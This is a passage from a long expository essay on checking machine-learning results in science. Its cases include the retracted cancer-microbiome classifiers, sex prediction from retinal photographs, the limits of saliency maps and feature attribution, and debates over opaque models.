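The second investigation began with a model that looked far more accurate. In *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach*, Poore, Kopylova and colleagues (2020) searched for traces of bacteria and viruses in 17,625 samples from The Cancer Genome Atlas, an American collection of sequences from tumours, healthy tissue and blood. They trained classifiers to recognise each type of cancer from its microbes, and most were between 95% and 100% accurate. The result suggested that doctors might one day detect cancer from microbial DNA in the blood, and it helped launch a company, Micronoma.

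Such accuracy can mean little for a rare cancer. Only 79 of the samples came from people with adrenocortical carcinoma, a cancer of the adrenal gland, so a program that always answered "some other cancer" would be right more than 99.5% of the time. Gihawi, Cooper and Brewer (2023) pointed out in *Caution regarding the specificities of pan-cancer microbial structure* that after the strictest removal of contaminants, only five of 33 classifiers were significantly more accurate than such a program.

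The adrenal classifier, one of the five, found about 96% of the adrenal tumours, and 71% of the samples it flagged were adrenal. Gihawi and colleagues therefore looked up the organisms it relied on. Hepandensovirus, which infects crustaceans, had the highest importance score, 9,431. The next highest was 973. Other classifiers relied on a bacterium from seaweed for bladder cancer, a virus of grapevines for cervical cancer and a microbe from hydrothermal vents for prostate cancer. The liver cancer classifier relied most on a more plausible group, the viruses that include hepatitis B, a known cause of that disease.

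A little-known virus could in principle live in human tumours, but Poore and colleagues had published their data, so others could check the raw counts. Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, found no Hepandensovirus reads (short stretches of sequence) in the adrenal tumours. Across all 17,625 samples, there were only two such reads, both in the same sample.

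### How zeros became a label

The classifiers had used counts that Poore and colleagues had normalised to remove differences between the laboratories. In the normalised table, 71 of the 79 adrenal tumours had exactly the same value for the virus, 3.078874655, and only 77 other samples had a value that low or lower.

A classifier can exploit this with a single rule: call a sample adrenal if its value is at or below 3.078874655. The rule finds 90% of the adrenal tumours and wrongly flags only 77 other samples. (Gihawi and colleagues print the rule with a "greater than" sign. That would select the remaining 17,477 samples, at most eight of them adrenal, so their counts must refer to values at or below the threshold.)

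A rule with a threshold depends only on the order of the normalised values, so a gap of 0.006 is as useful to the classifier as a gap of 6. Poore's team had argued in an earlier reply that a difference of 0.006 was insignificant, which is true for a biologist who wants to know whether a virus is common in a tumour, but not for the classifier.

The normalisation had two steps. First, Voom, a program designed for measuring gene activity, converted the counts to a scale on which even a zero becomes another number. A second program then adjusted the values for technical differences, such as which centre had sequenced the sample. Suppose the first step turns every zero into 3.10 and the second subtracts 0.02 from the values in every sample from one centre. If that centre handled most of the adrenal tumours and little else, a value of 3.08 now indicates that a sample is probably adrenal cancer,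 although neither program received the diagnosis.

Gihawi and colleagues suspected this kind of leak in their first letter, because cancer types and sequencing centres were closely linked. In the later paper they write that they do not know exactly where the calculation went wrong. Some cases are harder to explain by the centre alone. All 906 samples from patients with head and neck cancer had zero reads for another virus, Mulikevirus, yet after normalisation the 70 samples of healthy tissue had lower values than any of the tumours. Aaron Thomason, who commented on the case at Retraction Watch, a website that reports on withdrawn papers, offers a more specific explanation. He says that the team's own code had marked 191 genomes for removal, but 58 of them, including Hepandensovirus, stayed in by mistake. He has shared his code, but his analysis has not been peer reviewed.

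Gihawi and colleagues tested whether the classifiers as a whole depended on such labels, since a few striking viruses would not prove it. They selected 12,803 tumours and 66 microbes for which every raw count was zero, so the raw counts contained no information, and replaced each zero with its value from the normalised table. They then ran Poore and colleagues' own code on the result to build classifiers for 32 types of cancer. The typical classifier found 94% of the tumours of its type and correctly rejected 90% of the others. By a standard measure of accuracy, 14 of the 32 did at least as well as the originals.

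This experiment is the strongest evidence in the dispute. The raw table contained no microbes, so whatever the classifiers learned must have come from the normalisation. The experiment does not show that the original classifiers used only labels introduced by the normalisation, because the full table also contained microbes with many reads, though those reads had a separate problem.

### Human DNA counted as bacteria

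Almost all the DNA in a tumour sample is human. Poore and colleagues searched for microbial DNA by taking the reads that did not match a reference human genome and comparing them with 59,974 microbial genomes. But many human reads also do not match the reference, because they are damaged or mutated or because the reference has gaps. In the three cancers that Gihawi and colleagues re-analysed, between 1.4 and 3.3 million human reads per sample remained after this filtering.

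Those human reads could then match a bacterium by mistake. Published bacterial genomes include many unfinished drafts, and some contain stretches of human DNA that got in during laboratory work. The program looks for exact matches of at least 31 letters, and the database included no human genome for the human reads to match. The program therefore counted a human read as bacterial if it matched one of these stretches.

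Gihawi and colleagues traced this in one bladder tumour. Poore and colleagues had reported 327,985 reads from Streptococcus, a common genus of bacteria, but a search with finished genomes found only one read. When Gihawi and colleagues built a database from 10,270 Streptococcus genomes, including drafts, they again got many matches, about 1.4 million pairs of reads. Of these reads, 98.1% also matched human DNA, and adding the human genome to the database reduced the matches to 10,792. In 156 bladder samples, the average for Streptococcus fell from 560,000 reads to 36.

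The two errors are independent, so correcting one would have left the other in place. The human reads inflated the counts of common bacteria, while the normalisation made viruses that were not there seem informative.

### The defence and the retraction

Poore and largely the same team defended the conclusion in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues, 2024). They stress that the normalisation never used cancer type as an input. They also trained classifiers separately within each of seven sequencing centres, once on raw counts and once on normalised counts. The two sets of classifiers were about equally accurate and relied on similar microbes. They argue that if the normalisation had created the signal, the classifiers trained on raw counts should have been less accurate.

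This is a reasonable test of whether the raw counts differ between cancers, and apparently they do. But it does not refute the experiment with the empty table, where the raw counts could not have distinguished anything, or show that the difference comes from microbes in the tumours. Sepich-Poore and colleagues concede that the cancer types were unevenly spread across both sequencing centres and hospitals. Comparing samples within one sequencing centre does not remove differences between hospitals, so bacteria from a hospital's equipment could still identify a cancer that the hospital often treated.

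They report that only about 1% of the genomes in their database contained human DNA, and that removing every affected genus hardly changed the classifiers. But even 1% could matter, because one misplaced stretch of human DNA can match every human read that resembles it. They attribute the lower counts in the re-analysis mainly to a more complete human genome, which did not exist in 2020. That is a fair defence of what they did at the time, but it doesn't make the original counts right, because reads that disappear when the human reference improves were probably human.

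They then repeated the analysis on nearly all the samples, using their critics' method for filtering and identifying reads, and the cancers still differed. For a typical pair of cancer types, a classifier ranked a tumour of one type above a tumour of the other about 96.5% of the time.

*Nature* retracted the original paper in June 2024, with the agreement of all its authors. Retraction Watch reports that other papers had cited it 610 times by then. According to the retraction notice, reviewers had confirmed that some findings were affected and that the corresponding conclusions "are no longer supported". More than a dozen other studies had used the same data. Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin withdrew one of them, which had predicted patients' survival, after re-analysing their data with updated methods and failing to reproduce their results (*Retraction Note*, 2025).

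Part of the group that had found the errors extended its search to all 5,734 whole-genome data sets then available from the same collection, covering 25 types of cancer (Ge, Lu and colleagues, 2024, *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples*). According to a report on the published version by the charity ecancer, the researchers found microbes with known links to cancer, such as human papillomavirus and the stomach bacterium Helicobacter pylori. They also found likely contaminants, such as baker's yeast. The retracted study had typically counted 56 times as many microbial reads as they did. Steven Salzberg, who led the work at Johns Hopkins University, said they had found no association with microbes for many types of cancer.

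The two sides now agree on more than their papers suggest. *Systematic evaluation of TCGA tumor microbiota reveals context-dependent reliability* (Ma, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared the newer results of Sepich-Poore and colleagues with those of Ge and colleagues for 24 types of cancer. For about 20 of them, one side's set of microbes was more similar to the other side's set for the same cancer than to the other side's sets for different cancers. Ma and colleagues conclude that the patterns come from biology rather than from the processing.

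The comparison makes an error in one team's software less likely. But both teams started from the same sequences, so if a hospital or laboratory had contaminated the samples, both would find the same contaminants. In checks against independent medical tests, both teams detected human papillomavirus well but did poorly with Helicobacter pylori and hepatitis B. Only Ge and colleagues detected Epstein-Barr virus in stomach tumours. A review, *Interkingdom microbiome physiology in colorectal cancer* (2026), describes the dispute over faint microbial signals as unresolved. New tumour samples, with blank samples processed alongside them at every step, would help more than another analysis of the old sequences.

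### A person's sex from a photograph of the eye

The third case has a less complete answer. Eye doctors can't normally tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. In *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2018) found that a network trained on photographs from 284,335 patients could. Given one photograph of a man's retina and one of a woman's, it identified which was which 97% of the time. For smokers and non-smokers the figure was only 71%.

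Poplin and colleagues mapped the parts of the photographs that the networks relied on. The maps highlighted structures such as the blood vessels and the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. These are among the most prominent features of any such photograph, so the maps did not narrow the search much.

A model that predicts sex from photographs of the retina could be relying on some quirk of the collection it was trained on. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, trained a model on 84,743 photographs from UK Biobank, a large British health study. It correctly predicted sex for 86.5% of new photographs from the same source and 78.6% of 252 photographs from an eye hospital. Some of its accuracy was therefore specific to the first collection or its healthier patients, but most of it carried over. Among the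 hospital photographs, the model was correct for 85.4% of healthy eyes, but only 69.4% of eyes with disease in the fovea, the small pit where vision is sharpest. This suggests that the fovea contains part of the signal, although disease there may also affect the rest of the photograph.

Ilanchezian, Kobak and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Gender Classification from Retinal Fundus Images Using BagNets*, used a network that classifies small patches of the photograph separately and averages the results, so it cannot use the overall layout of the eye. It predicted gender about as well as an ordinary network, which shows that small details are enough. Patches from the optic disc mostly counted towards "male", and patches from the macula, the area around the fovea, mostly towards "female". The researchers did not find out what differed in these patches between men and women.

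Researchers have to measure the differences between men's and women's fundus photographs before they can name them. In *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans to Determine Sex of Individuals*, Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2020) measured features such as colour, the shape of the optic disc and the course of the vessels in 112 healthy volunteers. A simple formula combining these measurements ranked a man and a woman correctly about 78% of the time.

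Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, used a network's saliency maps only as a source of ideas. They proceeded in four steps:

1. Train a network to recognise sex.
2. Study the maps and write down possible differences between men's and women's eyes. They listed 14.
3. Measure each one in a separate set of photographs. Nine differed significantly.
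4. Measure those nine again in another new set. Five differed again.

In men, the network of vessels was longer and had more branches and branching points. The vessels also covered more of the upper outer part of the retina, and the area around the optic disc was darker. Delavari and colleagues then taught 26 eye doctors to look for such differences. The doctors did no better than chance before the training and significantly better afterwards.

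Measuring the differences again in new photographs avoids double dipping, which means testing a pattern on the same data that suggested it. The doctors' improvement shows that the differences are large enough for people to use. Neither result shows that the network relied on these differences. Three of the five also describe nearly the same thing, the extent of the vessels.

It is hard to say how much of the original accuracy these findings explain. The 78% figure from Yamashita and colleagues and the 97% figure from Poplin and colleagues come from different people and different cameras, so the gap between them is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a good deal remains unexplained. The method that Guo and colleagues used for fingerprints would suit this problem. One could train networks on drawings of the vessels alone, on photographs without vessels, and on photographs with the colour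 around the disc made uniform, then compare their accuracy on the same patients.

### Reading the model or changing the data

Reading a model can still be useful. The importance scores for the adrenal classifier were probably correct, because the classifier did depend on the column labelled Hepandensovirus. But the scores did not show that the numbers in that column had nothing to do with a virus. To find that out, someone had to know that the virus infects shrimp, find this odd and open the raw table. If the column had been labelled with the name of a common human bacterium instead, the result would have looked like a discovery.

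Retraining on altered data has a different weakness. A new network was trained on each version of the fingerprints, so the experiment shows that the direction of the ridges is enough to match fingers, but it doesn't show that the original network used it. The saliency maps were useful here because they examined the original kind of network.

Going back to the raw values takes the least effort, but it needs a table in which a person can recognise an impossible entry, such as a virus with no reads. A photograph of a retina has no such entries, which is partly why the third investigation took several teams and is still incomplete. Checking raw values also requires access to the original data and code. Gihawi and colleagues could compare the two tables and rerun the classifiers only because Poore and colleagues had published their raw counts, normalised values and code.

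## When does an explanation of a model mislead?

The importance scores for the adrenal cancer classifier described the classifier accurately, but they pointed to a virus that was not in the tumours. Other explanations are wrong about the model itself. Some methods for making saliency maps draw almost the same outline around a tumour whatever the network has learned, so the outline does not prove that the network recognised the tumour.

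### Maps that stay the same when the model changes

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used two tests to find such methods in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the maps before and after each step. In the second, they trained new networks on the same images with shuffled labels and checked whether the maps changed. A network trained this way can memorise its training labels, but it does no better than guessing on new images, because there is no real link between image and label for it to learn or for a map to show.

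Plain saliency maps, which show slopes, changed in both tests. So did maps from GradCAM, which uses the slopes at a late layer to mark broad regions of the image. Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative slopes to zero on the way back through the network, produced the same map even after every layer had random weights. This is probably because it alters the slopes. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the methods that leave the slopes unaltered were sensitive to randomisation. The maps from Guided Backpropagation looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any trained model. The outline of a bird seems a sensible explanation for the answer "bird", so someone who checks the map by eye is unlikely to notice the problem.

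Multiplying each slope by the pixel's value can also preserve the shape of the image. Take four pixels of a handwritten digit with the values 0, 0, 5 and 5, where 0 is black. A trained network with slopes of 2, −1, 3 and 1 gives products of 0, 0, 15 and 5. A random network with slopes of −1, 4, −2 and 3 gives products of 0, 0, −10 and 15. The digit stands out both times because a black pixel always gets 0. Adebayo and colleagues found that the shapes also remained visible in real networks after several layers were randomised, although the correlation between the signed values before and after fell to zero almost at once.

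*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) accepts that a map should depend on the model, but argues against ranking methods by how much their maps change when the model's layers are randomised. A map of pure noise resembles no other map, so it scores very well while explaining nothing. Randomising only the layers near the output also leaves the earlier layers intact. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the output can't depend on it, and a correct map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation.

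Binder and colleagues also blurred the regions that each method scored highest and measured the effect on the network's answer. Guided Backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation, which several of the team had helped develop, did much better than plain slopes, although both had done badly in the randomisation test. This may be because outlines usually coincide with objects, and blurring an object changes the network's answer. An edge detector might do well for the same reason. The randomisation test is therefore better for rejecting methods than for choosing among those that pass. A map that stays the same when every weight is random can't show what a particular network has learned.

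Other kinds of explanation have the same weakness. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it tested many places without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results for neural networks, including cases where sparse autoencoders found apparently meaningful components in networks with random weights. In the paper's own demonstration, a simple classifier used the embeddings of a random language network to predict, with some success, whether film reviews were positive. This was possible because even a random network passes on some information about the words.

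*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends also running every analysis on a randomised copy of the network. If a classifier reads a concept from the trained network with 80% accuracy and from the random copy with 70%, training accounts for only 10 percentage points of the accuracy.

### Attributions that cannot answer the question

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proved that SHAP and Integrated Gradients can be useless for answering the common question of what happens to the output if one feature changes a little. Both methods produce attributions that add up to the output, which may make them seem safer than slopes. SHAP is a popular program for estimating Shapley values. Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline such as a black image, moves gradually to the actual image and adds up the effects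 of each pixel on the way.

A model with a single feature is enough to show why. Suppose the feature is 0 at the baseline and 1 for the patient. The attribution must then equal the model's output at 1 minus its output at 0. The output of each model below follows one straight line from 0 to 0.5 and another from 0.5 onwards.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.5 | Output at 1 | Attribution | If the feature rises slightly above 1 |
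|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | output rises |
| B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | output falls |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | output stays the same |
| D | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | output rises |

Models A, B and C have the same attribution but behave differently near the patient. Model D has an attribution of zero, although its output rises faster than that of model A. The general proof works in the same way. It leaves the model unchanged near the patient and bends it elsewhere until the attribution has any value one likes. The theorem has four conditions:

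- The attributions are complete, meaning that they add up to the difference between the output for the object and the average output over the baseline.
- They are linear. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone. This extends the example to models with many features.
- The baseline includes values of the feature outside the small range that the question concerns.
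- The possible models include ones that behave in any given way near the object and consist of straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this.

Someone who uses only the attribution to decide between two behaviours, such as "rises" and "falls", may do no better than a coin toss. In the worst case, their probability of being right when the output rises and their probability of being right when it falls add up to at most 1, the same total as for a coin toss.

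To measure how often attributions fail in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight data sets. For individual features, they asked whether raising the feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. They found the true answers by changing the feature and running the network again. Answers based on SHAP and Integrated Gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every test. Slopes and other methods that use only the network's behavior near the object sometimes did much better on tables of data. On images, every method was about as accurate as guessing, though the features were single pixels, which seldom change the output much on their own.

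Such mistakes could matter in medicine. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on survival. But effects that cancel out can also produce a value of zero, as in model D.

Bilodeau and colleagues advise stating the question precisely and then testing it by running the model. Suppose the output can change by at most 1 for each unit of the feature, and a researcher wants to know whether it changes by 0.01 anywhere within a range of 0.05. If it does, it must differ from its original value along at least a fifth of that range. Each value tried at random then has at least a 20% chance of revealing a change, and 11 runs will find one more than 90% of the time. The number of runs needed rises steeply when several features may change together. For ten features, they calculate that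 the same kind of question takes about 20,000 runs, which is still feasible for most models.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different limit, which affects even very simple models with a group of correlated features. It recommends scoring groups of features instead of single ones.

### Methods that disagree

Two attribution methods can rank features differently without either being wrong. If a model's output is 2x₁ + 10x₂ and a patient has x₁ = 6 and x₂ = 1, the second feature has the steeper slope (10 against 2), but the first contributes more to the output (12 against 10). A researcher needs the slopes to work out how to change the output, and the contributions to explain where it came from.

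Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how often explanation methods disagree, using six methods on four data sets. In one data set, a neural network classified criminal defendants' risk of reoffending from seven features. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods' rankings of the features by importance were negatively correlated for at least some defendants. On news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the 11 most important words.

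LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's answers near one object, and a version of SHAP both scored patches of photographs, and their scores had a rank correlation of 0.90. The correlation was only 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and a method that averages slopes over noisy copies of the image, which both scored single pixels. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the size of the scored units matters, though the methods also differed.

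Some measures of agreement can be high by chance. Krishna and colleagues counted how many of the top five features two methods had in common for the defendants. Two sets of five features picked at random from the same seven share 3.6 on average, so an agreement of 71% would be no better than chance.

In one set of interviews, 21 of 25 data scientists said they had often run into disagreements between explanation methods. In 86% of responses to a separate survey, people either settled disagreements by an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to settle them. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. This may spare people some confusion, but agreement between methods is weak evidence that an explanation is right if the model was trained to make them agree.

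### Borrowed tools for explaining clusters

Analysts also apply such methods to clusters through a surrogate classifier. Connor, Jurek-Loughrey and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Feature Importance*, tested whether this approach finds the patterns in a cluster. They made 120 artificial clusters, each with 500 objects and between 10 and 100 features. In each cluster they planted a pattern that involved two to four of the features and applied to 80% of the objects. The chosen features might all be high, for example, or rise and fall together.

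They tried LIME, principal components and a random forest, which is a classifier that combines many decision trees. They scored each feature in the forest by how much its accuracy fell when they shuffled that feature's values. These are the average shares of planted features that came out on top:

| Planted pattern | Random forest | Principal components |
|---|---|---|
| Two features rise and fall together | 95% | 100% |
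| Two features are high | 100% | 80% |
| Two features are low | 95% | 5% |
| Three features are high | 97% | 100% |
| Three features are low | 100% | 27% |
| Two features are high and two are low | 88% | 53% |

The forest did well on every pattern, but principal components were unreliable. They treat high and low values symmetrically, so the poor results for low values probably come from how Connor and colleagues generated the data.

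Even the forest's scores would be hard to use on real data. Connor and colleagues knew how many features they had planted, so they looked at that many from the top of the list. An analyst wouldn't know that number and would have to guess where in the list the relevant features end. In the last pattern, the lowest-scoring planted feature scored only 0.0012 higher, on average, than the highest-scoring irrelevant one.

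None of the methods showed how the features were related. In one cluster with two negatively correlated features, LIME's two strongest rules were that the first is low and that the second is low. A reader would probably conclude that both tend to be low together, but a negative correlation means that one tends to be low when the other is high. The study used only artificial clusters whose irrelevant features were independent, so correlated features such as genes may be even harder to explain.

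### Equally good models that use different features

Even a perfect explanation covers only the model that somebody happened to train. Suppose that 50 of 100 patients are ill, and that two yes-or-no tests, A and B, are each right for 80 patients. Both tests are right for 64 patients and both are wrong for four. They contradict each other for the remaining 32, of whom half are ill whichever test is positive. There are 16 possible rules for predicting illness from two such tests. No rule gets more than 80 patients right, and four rules get exactly 80:

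| Predict illness if | Correct | Correct with A shuffled | Correct with B shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is positive | 80 | 50 | 80 |
| B is positive | 80 | 80 | 50 |
| either is positive | 80 | 65 | 65 |
| both are positive | 80 | 65 | 65 |

Shuffling a test's results among the patients shows how much a rule relies on that test (the table gives averages). A hospital using the first rule would report that only A matters, while one using the second would report that only B matters. Each report would be accurate about that hospital's rule but misleading about the disease.

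*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this kind of problem underspecification and suggests allowing fewer kinds of explanation, for example only the simplest. Allowing only the simplest here would leave the rules that use A alone or B alone, which are equally simple.

Researchers can instead study the whole set of good models, often called the Rashomon set after a film whose witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. In the example, shuffling A reduces the number of correct predictions by between 0 and 30, depending on the rule, so the data don't show that A is necessary. The same is true of B. But no good rule ignores both tests, and all four rules make the same prediction for each of the 68 patients whose tests agree. A third test that mattered in every good model would have to contain information that the other two lack, while doctors could stop using a test that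 mattered in none of them.

To measure how much importance scores vary among good models, researchers have to decide how good a model must be to count, and a looser standard usually gives a wider range of scores. They also can't list every good neural network. They can sample some by training the same network from several random starts, but networks of the same design may resemble one another more than they resemble other good models. If so, the range of scores will look narrower than it is.

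### Convincing stories about meaningless groups

Even if every good model relies on the same genes, someone still has to say what those genes have in common, and people can often find an answer even when the genes have nothing in common. *Scientists’ sense making when hypothesizing about disease mechanisms from expression data* describes how researchers connect related genes to biological events and then read until they know enough to construct a convincing narrative. Biologists have linked so many genes to so many processes that a reader can usually find material for a story in a random list. If someone compares 20 random genes with 5,000 categories of gene function and accepts any p-value below 0.01, chance alone can produce up to about 50 matches. A statistical correction can remove most of these matches, but it doesn't account for all the stories a reader might try.

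In *A Critical Assessment of Storytelling*, Pavlidis, Jensen and colleagues (2012) discuss this habit in studies that scan genomes for signs of natural selection. These studies often produce a long list of regions, and researchers then look up the functions of the genes in them. *Where there is life there is wishful thinking* (2013), a commentary on the paper, warns that researchers may see selection where there is none, because there is no null hypothesis for what "makes sense".

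Psychologists encountered this problem much earlier with factor analysis, which replaces many measured features with a few underlying factors that the researcher then names. In *Derivation of Theory by Means of Factor Analysis*, Armstrong (1967) analyzed data from a simple model whose factors he knew. The analysis accounted for much of the variation but missed those factors. Other choices in the analysis might have recovered them, but a researcher with real data would not have known that anything was wrong.

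A year later, in *On the interpretation of factor analysis*, Armstrong and Soelberg (1968) published an example whose factors seemed meaningful and were easy to interpret, although a measure of reliability would have shown that the factors were worthless. They also surveyed 46 recent papers from six journals and found that two thirds included no such measure.

Armstrong and Soelberg knew that their factors were worthless, so their example shows that worthless factors can be given a good story, but not how often experts would believe it. *DECODE* (2026) comes closer to testing this by observing experts as they judged machine-written labels for components of a text-processing model. One expert saw no common theme in a component's examples and adopted a suggested one, "careful examination of records", but then noticed several mismatches and marked the label for revision. Another rejected the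 label "missing" and later realised that it fitted phrases such as "citation omitted". The suggestions clearly influenced what the experts looked for, but the experts could still notice errors. To measure how often experts find themes that aren't there, a study would have to include randomly chosen sets of examples.

### Checks with a known answer

Biologists could test their own interpretations of clusters in a similar way. A colleague simulates 19 data sets that contain no groups, clusters each one and lists the genes that best distinguish one of its clusters. The colleague mixes these 19 lists with the list from the real cluster, and the biologist picks the one that makes the most biological sense. The biologist would pick the real list by chance only one time in 20. This supplies the missing null hypothesis, although a cluster of damaged cells might also pass the test.

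An analyst can test the explanation method by planting a pattern in real data. One way is to raise the counts of ten genes in some of the cells, cluster all the cells again and see whether the method names those genes. The other genes keep their natural correlations, which makes this a harder test than the artificial clusters of Connor and colleagues. If the method misses the planted pattern, it would probably miss similar real patterns, but a method that finds it may still miss more complicated patterns.

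The most direct way to learn whether a model uses a feature is to change the feature and run the model again. But the model may use the feature even if its output stays the same. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes networks in which several pathways can each produce the same output, so blocking one has no effect because another takes over. Researchers can guard against this by changing several features or blocking several pathways at once. They should also check that the altered objects resemble real ones, since a model's response to a cell that could not exist may mean little. Because the experiment changes only a number in a table, it doesn't show what changing a gene would do in a living cell.

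An explanation of a group also becomes more credible if it predicts something that nobody has yet measured. Wetzel and colleagues distinguish verifying an idea that researchers already had about a model from discovering a concept they did not expect. Researchers can turn an unexpected concept into an idea to verify by writing down what should follow from it before they collect new data. If biologists think that the cells in a group are fighting a virus, they could predict that cells in the same group from new donors will contain certain proteins that the clustering never used. They should also test some of their less promising predictions, because a team that tests only its best ones will overestimate how often it is right. The new samples should come from another laboratory, since a shortcut that worked on the first laboratory's samples may also work on new samples from that laboratory.

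## Should science refuse results that nobody can explain?

Scientists may not know why a method grouped certain cells together, even when the same group appears in another laboratory's samples and has the proteins that biologists predicted. A journal then has to decide whether to publish the result, other scientists whether to believe it, and sometimes a doctor or a court whether to act on it. These are separate decisions and can have different answers. Journals publish many findings that most readers doubt, and a doctor may believe a prediction but not be certain enough to operate because of it.

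### What journals and checklists require

Many journals ask researchers to fill in a reporting checklist. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) provides one with 32 items for any field in which a machine-learning model's performance serves as evidence for a scientific claim. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) provides another, with 27 main items, for models that predict a patient's diagnosis or future health. No item in either list requires researchers to explain why their model gives the answers it does.

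Collins and colleagues acknowledge that this can be hard to tell, since many machine-learning models don't reduce to a simple equation and sometimes it isn't even clear which features a model uses. So they ask for the model itself, as a formula, as code or as a service to which others can send data, so that outsiders can test it on new patients. Kapoor and colleagues ask for every step between the raw data and the model, a reason why each feature is legitimate, evidence that the finding holds elsewhere, and the conditions in which the researchers don't expect it to hold. Kapoor's first two requests cover the kind of mistake that ruined the cancer microbiome study, and a referee could have pursued them without knowing how the classifiers worked.

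Some checklists for narrower fields go a little further. CLAIM, which covers medical imaging, calls for researchers to describe their methods for explaining the model, such as saliency maps, but they can do that without having a correct explanation. Individual referees can also demand more than any checklist does. Guo and colleagues did not look further into what their fingerprint network was using until *Science Advances* had rejected their paper.

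So these checklists mostly require that others be able to check a result, and researchers often fail to meet even that standard. Kapoor and colleagues cite a study of 1,792 papers whose authors had promised to share their data on request but, in 93% of cases, didn't. The editors of a special issue on predicting children's lives spent 13 months trying to reproduce the results of 12 papers from the data and code, and succeeded with seven. Checklists may help. In 2018, about half of the papers submitted to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, came with code and data. The next year the organisers introduced a checklist that recommended including them, and the share rose above 75%.

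### The case for transparency

The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave the best-known definition of opacity. In short, a process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person, given the kind of creature they are, can't know every element of the process that bears on whether to believe the result. Ratti (2026) quotes the main part of the definition in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*.

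Even k-means can be opaque by this standard. When Zheng and colleagues clustered about 68,000 cells into ten groups using 50 principal components, each round compared every cell with every centre on every component, which required 68,000 × 10 × 50, or 34 million, squared differences. Someone checking one per second nonstop would need more than a year for a single round. It is debatable whether all of those steps "bear on" the result, since a person who understands the rule can check a few and trust a computer with the rest. A person can't check a neural network this way, because training produces the rule and nobody has written it down in terms a person could follow.

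Humphreys thought that computational methods "push humans away from the centre of the epistemological enterprise". In 2004 he concluded that computational science would have to stop insisting on transparency, because people cannot overcome the limits that make computational processes opaque to them. He didn't ask scientists to refuse opaque results, though people often cite him in support of transparency.

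Creel is less willing to give it up. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, she argues that opacity makes it harder to explain things scientifically and to detect artefacts. She distinguishes three things a scientist might be able to see: the algorithm, the way a programmer has turned it into code, and the way the code ran on particular hardware and data. The distinction is useful because each can be hidden while the others are visible. For example, the algorithm behind the tutorial's nine groups of blood cells is public, but other researchers who reported the same settings got eight, presumably because of something in the code or the run. In the cancer microbiome study, too, the fault lay in what happened to the data before they reached the classifiers. A scientist who suspects an artefact may therefore learn more from the raw data and a record of the run than from a perfect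 account of the algorithm.

Another argument starts from the main goal of science, which Wetzel and colleagues take to be understanding the world. A correct prediction that nobody understands would not meet that goal, however useful it was. This is a reason to keep working on an unexplained result, but not to think it false.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin wants researchers to avoid the problem by building models that people can read from the start. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, summarise her objection to explanations added afterwards. A surrogate model shows one way the original might work, but the original may work quite differently. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica built a model that reproduced its scores, found that their model was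 biased against black defendants, and concluded that COMPAS was too. Rudin replied that they had shown bias only in their own model.

Readable models take specialists more work to build, and scientists disagree about whether they are also less accurate. Rudin thinks that with enough effort, researchers can usually make them comparably accurate. Three physicists who reviewed neural networks at the Large Hadron Collider expected readable models to be less accurate in general. An experiment on jets by Faucett and colleagues gives some support to both sides. Their small network, which used seven named quantities, did as well as the opaque network, but they found the seventh by using the opaque network as a guide.

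### An opaque result as a hint

Philosophers have long separated how a scientist comes to think of an idea from how the scientist shows that it is true. If a chemist gets an idea from a dream and an experiment confirms it, nobody asks whether the dream was reliable. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) argues that a neural network can play the same part as the dream. If the network only suggests where to look, and scientists then establish the claim by other means, the network's opacity doesn't weaken the claim.

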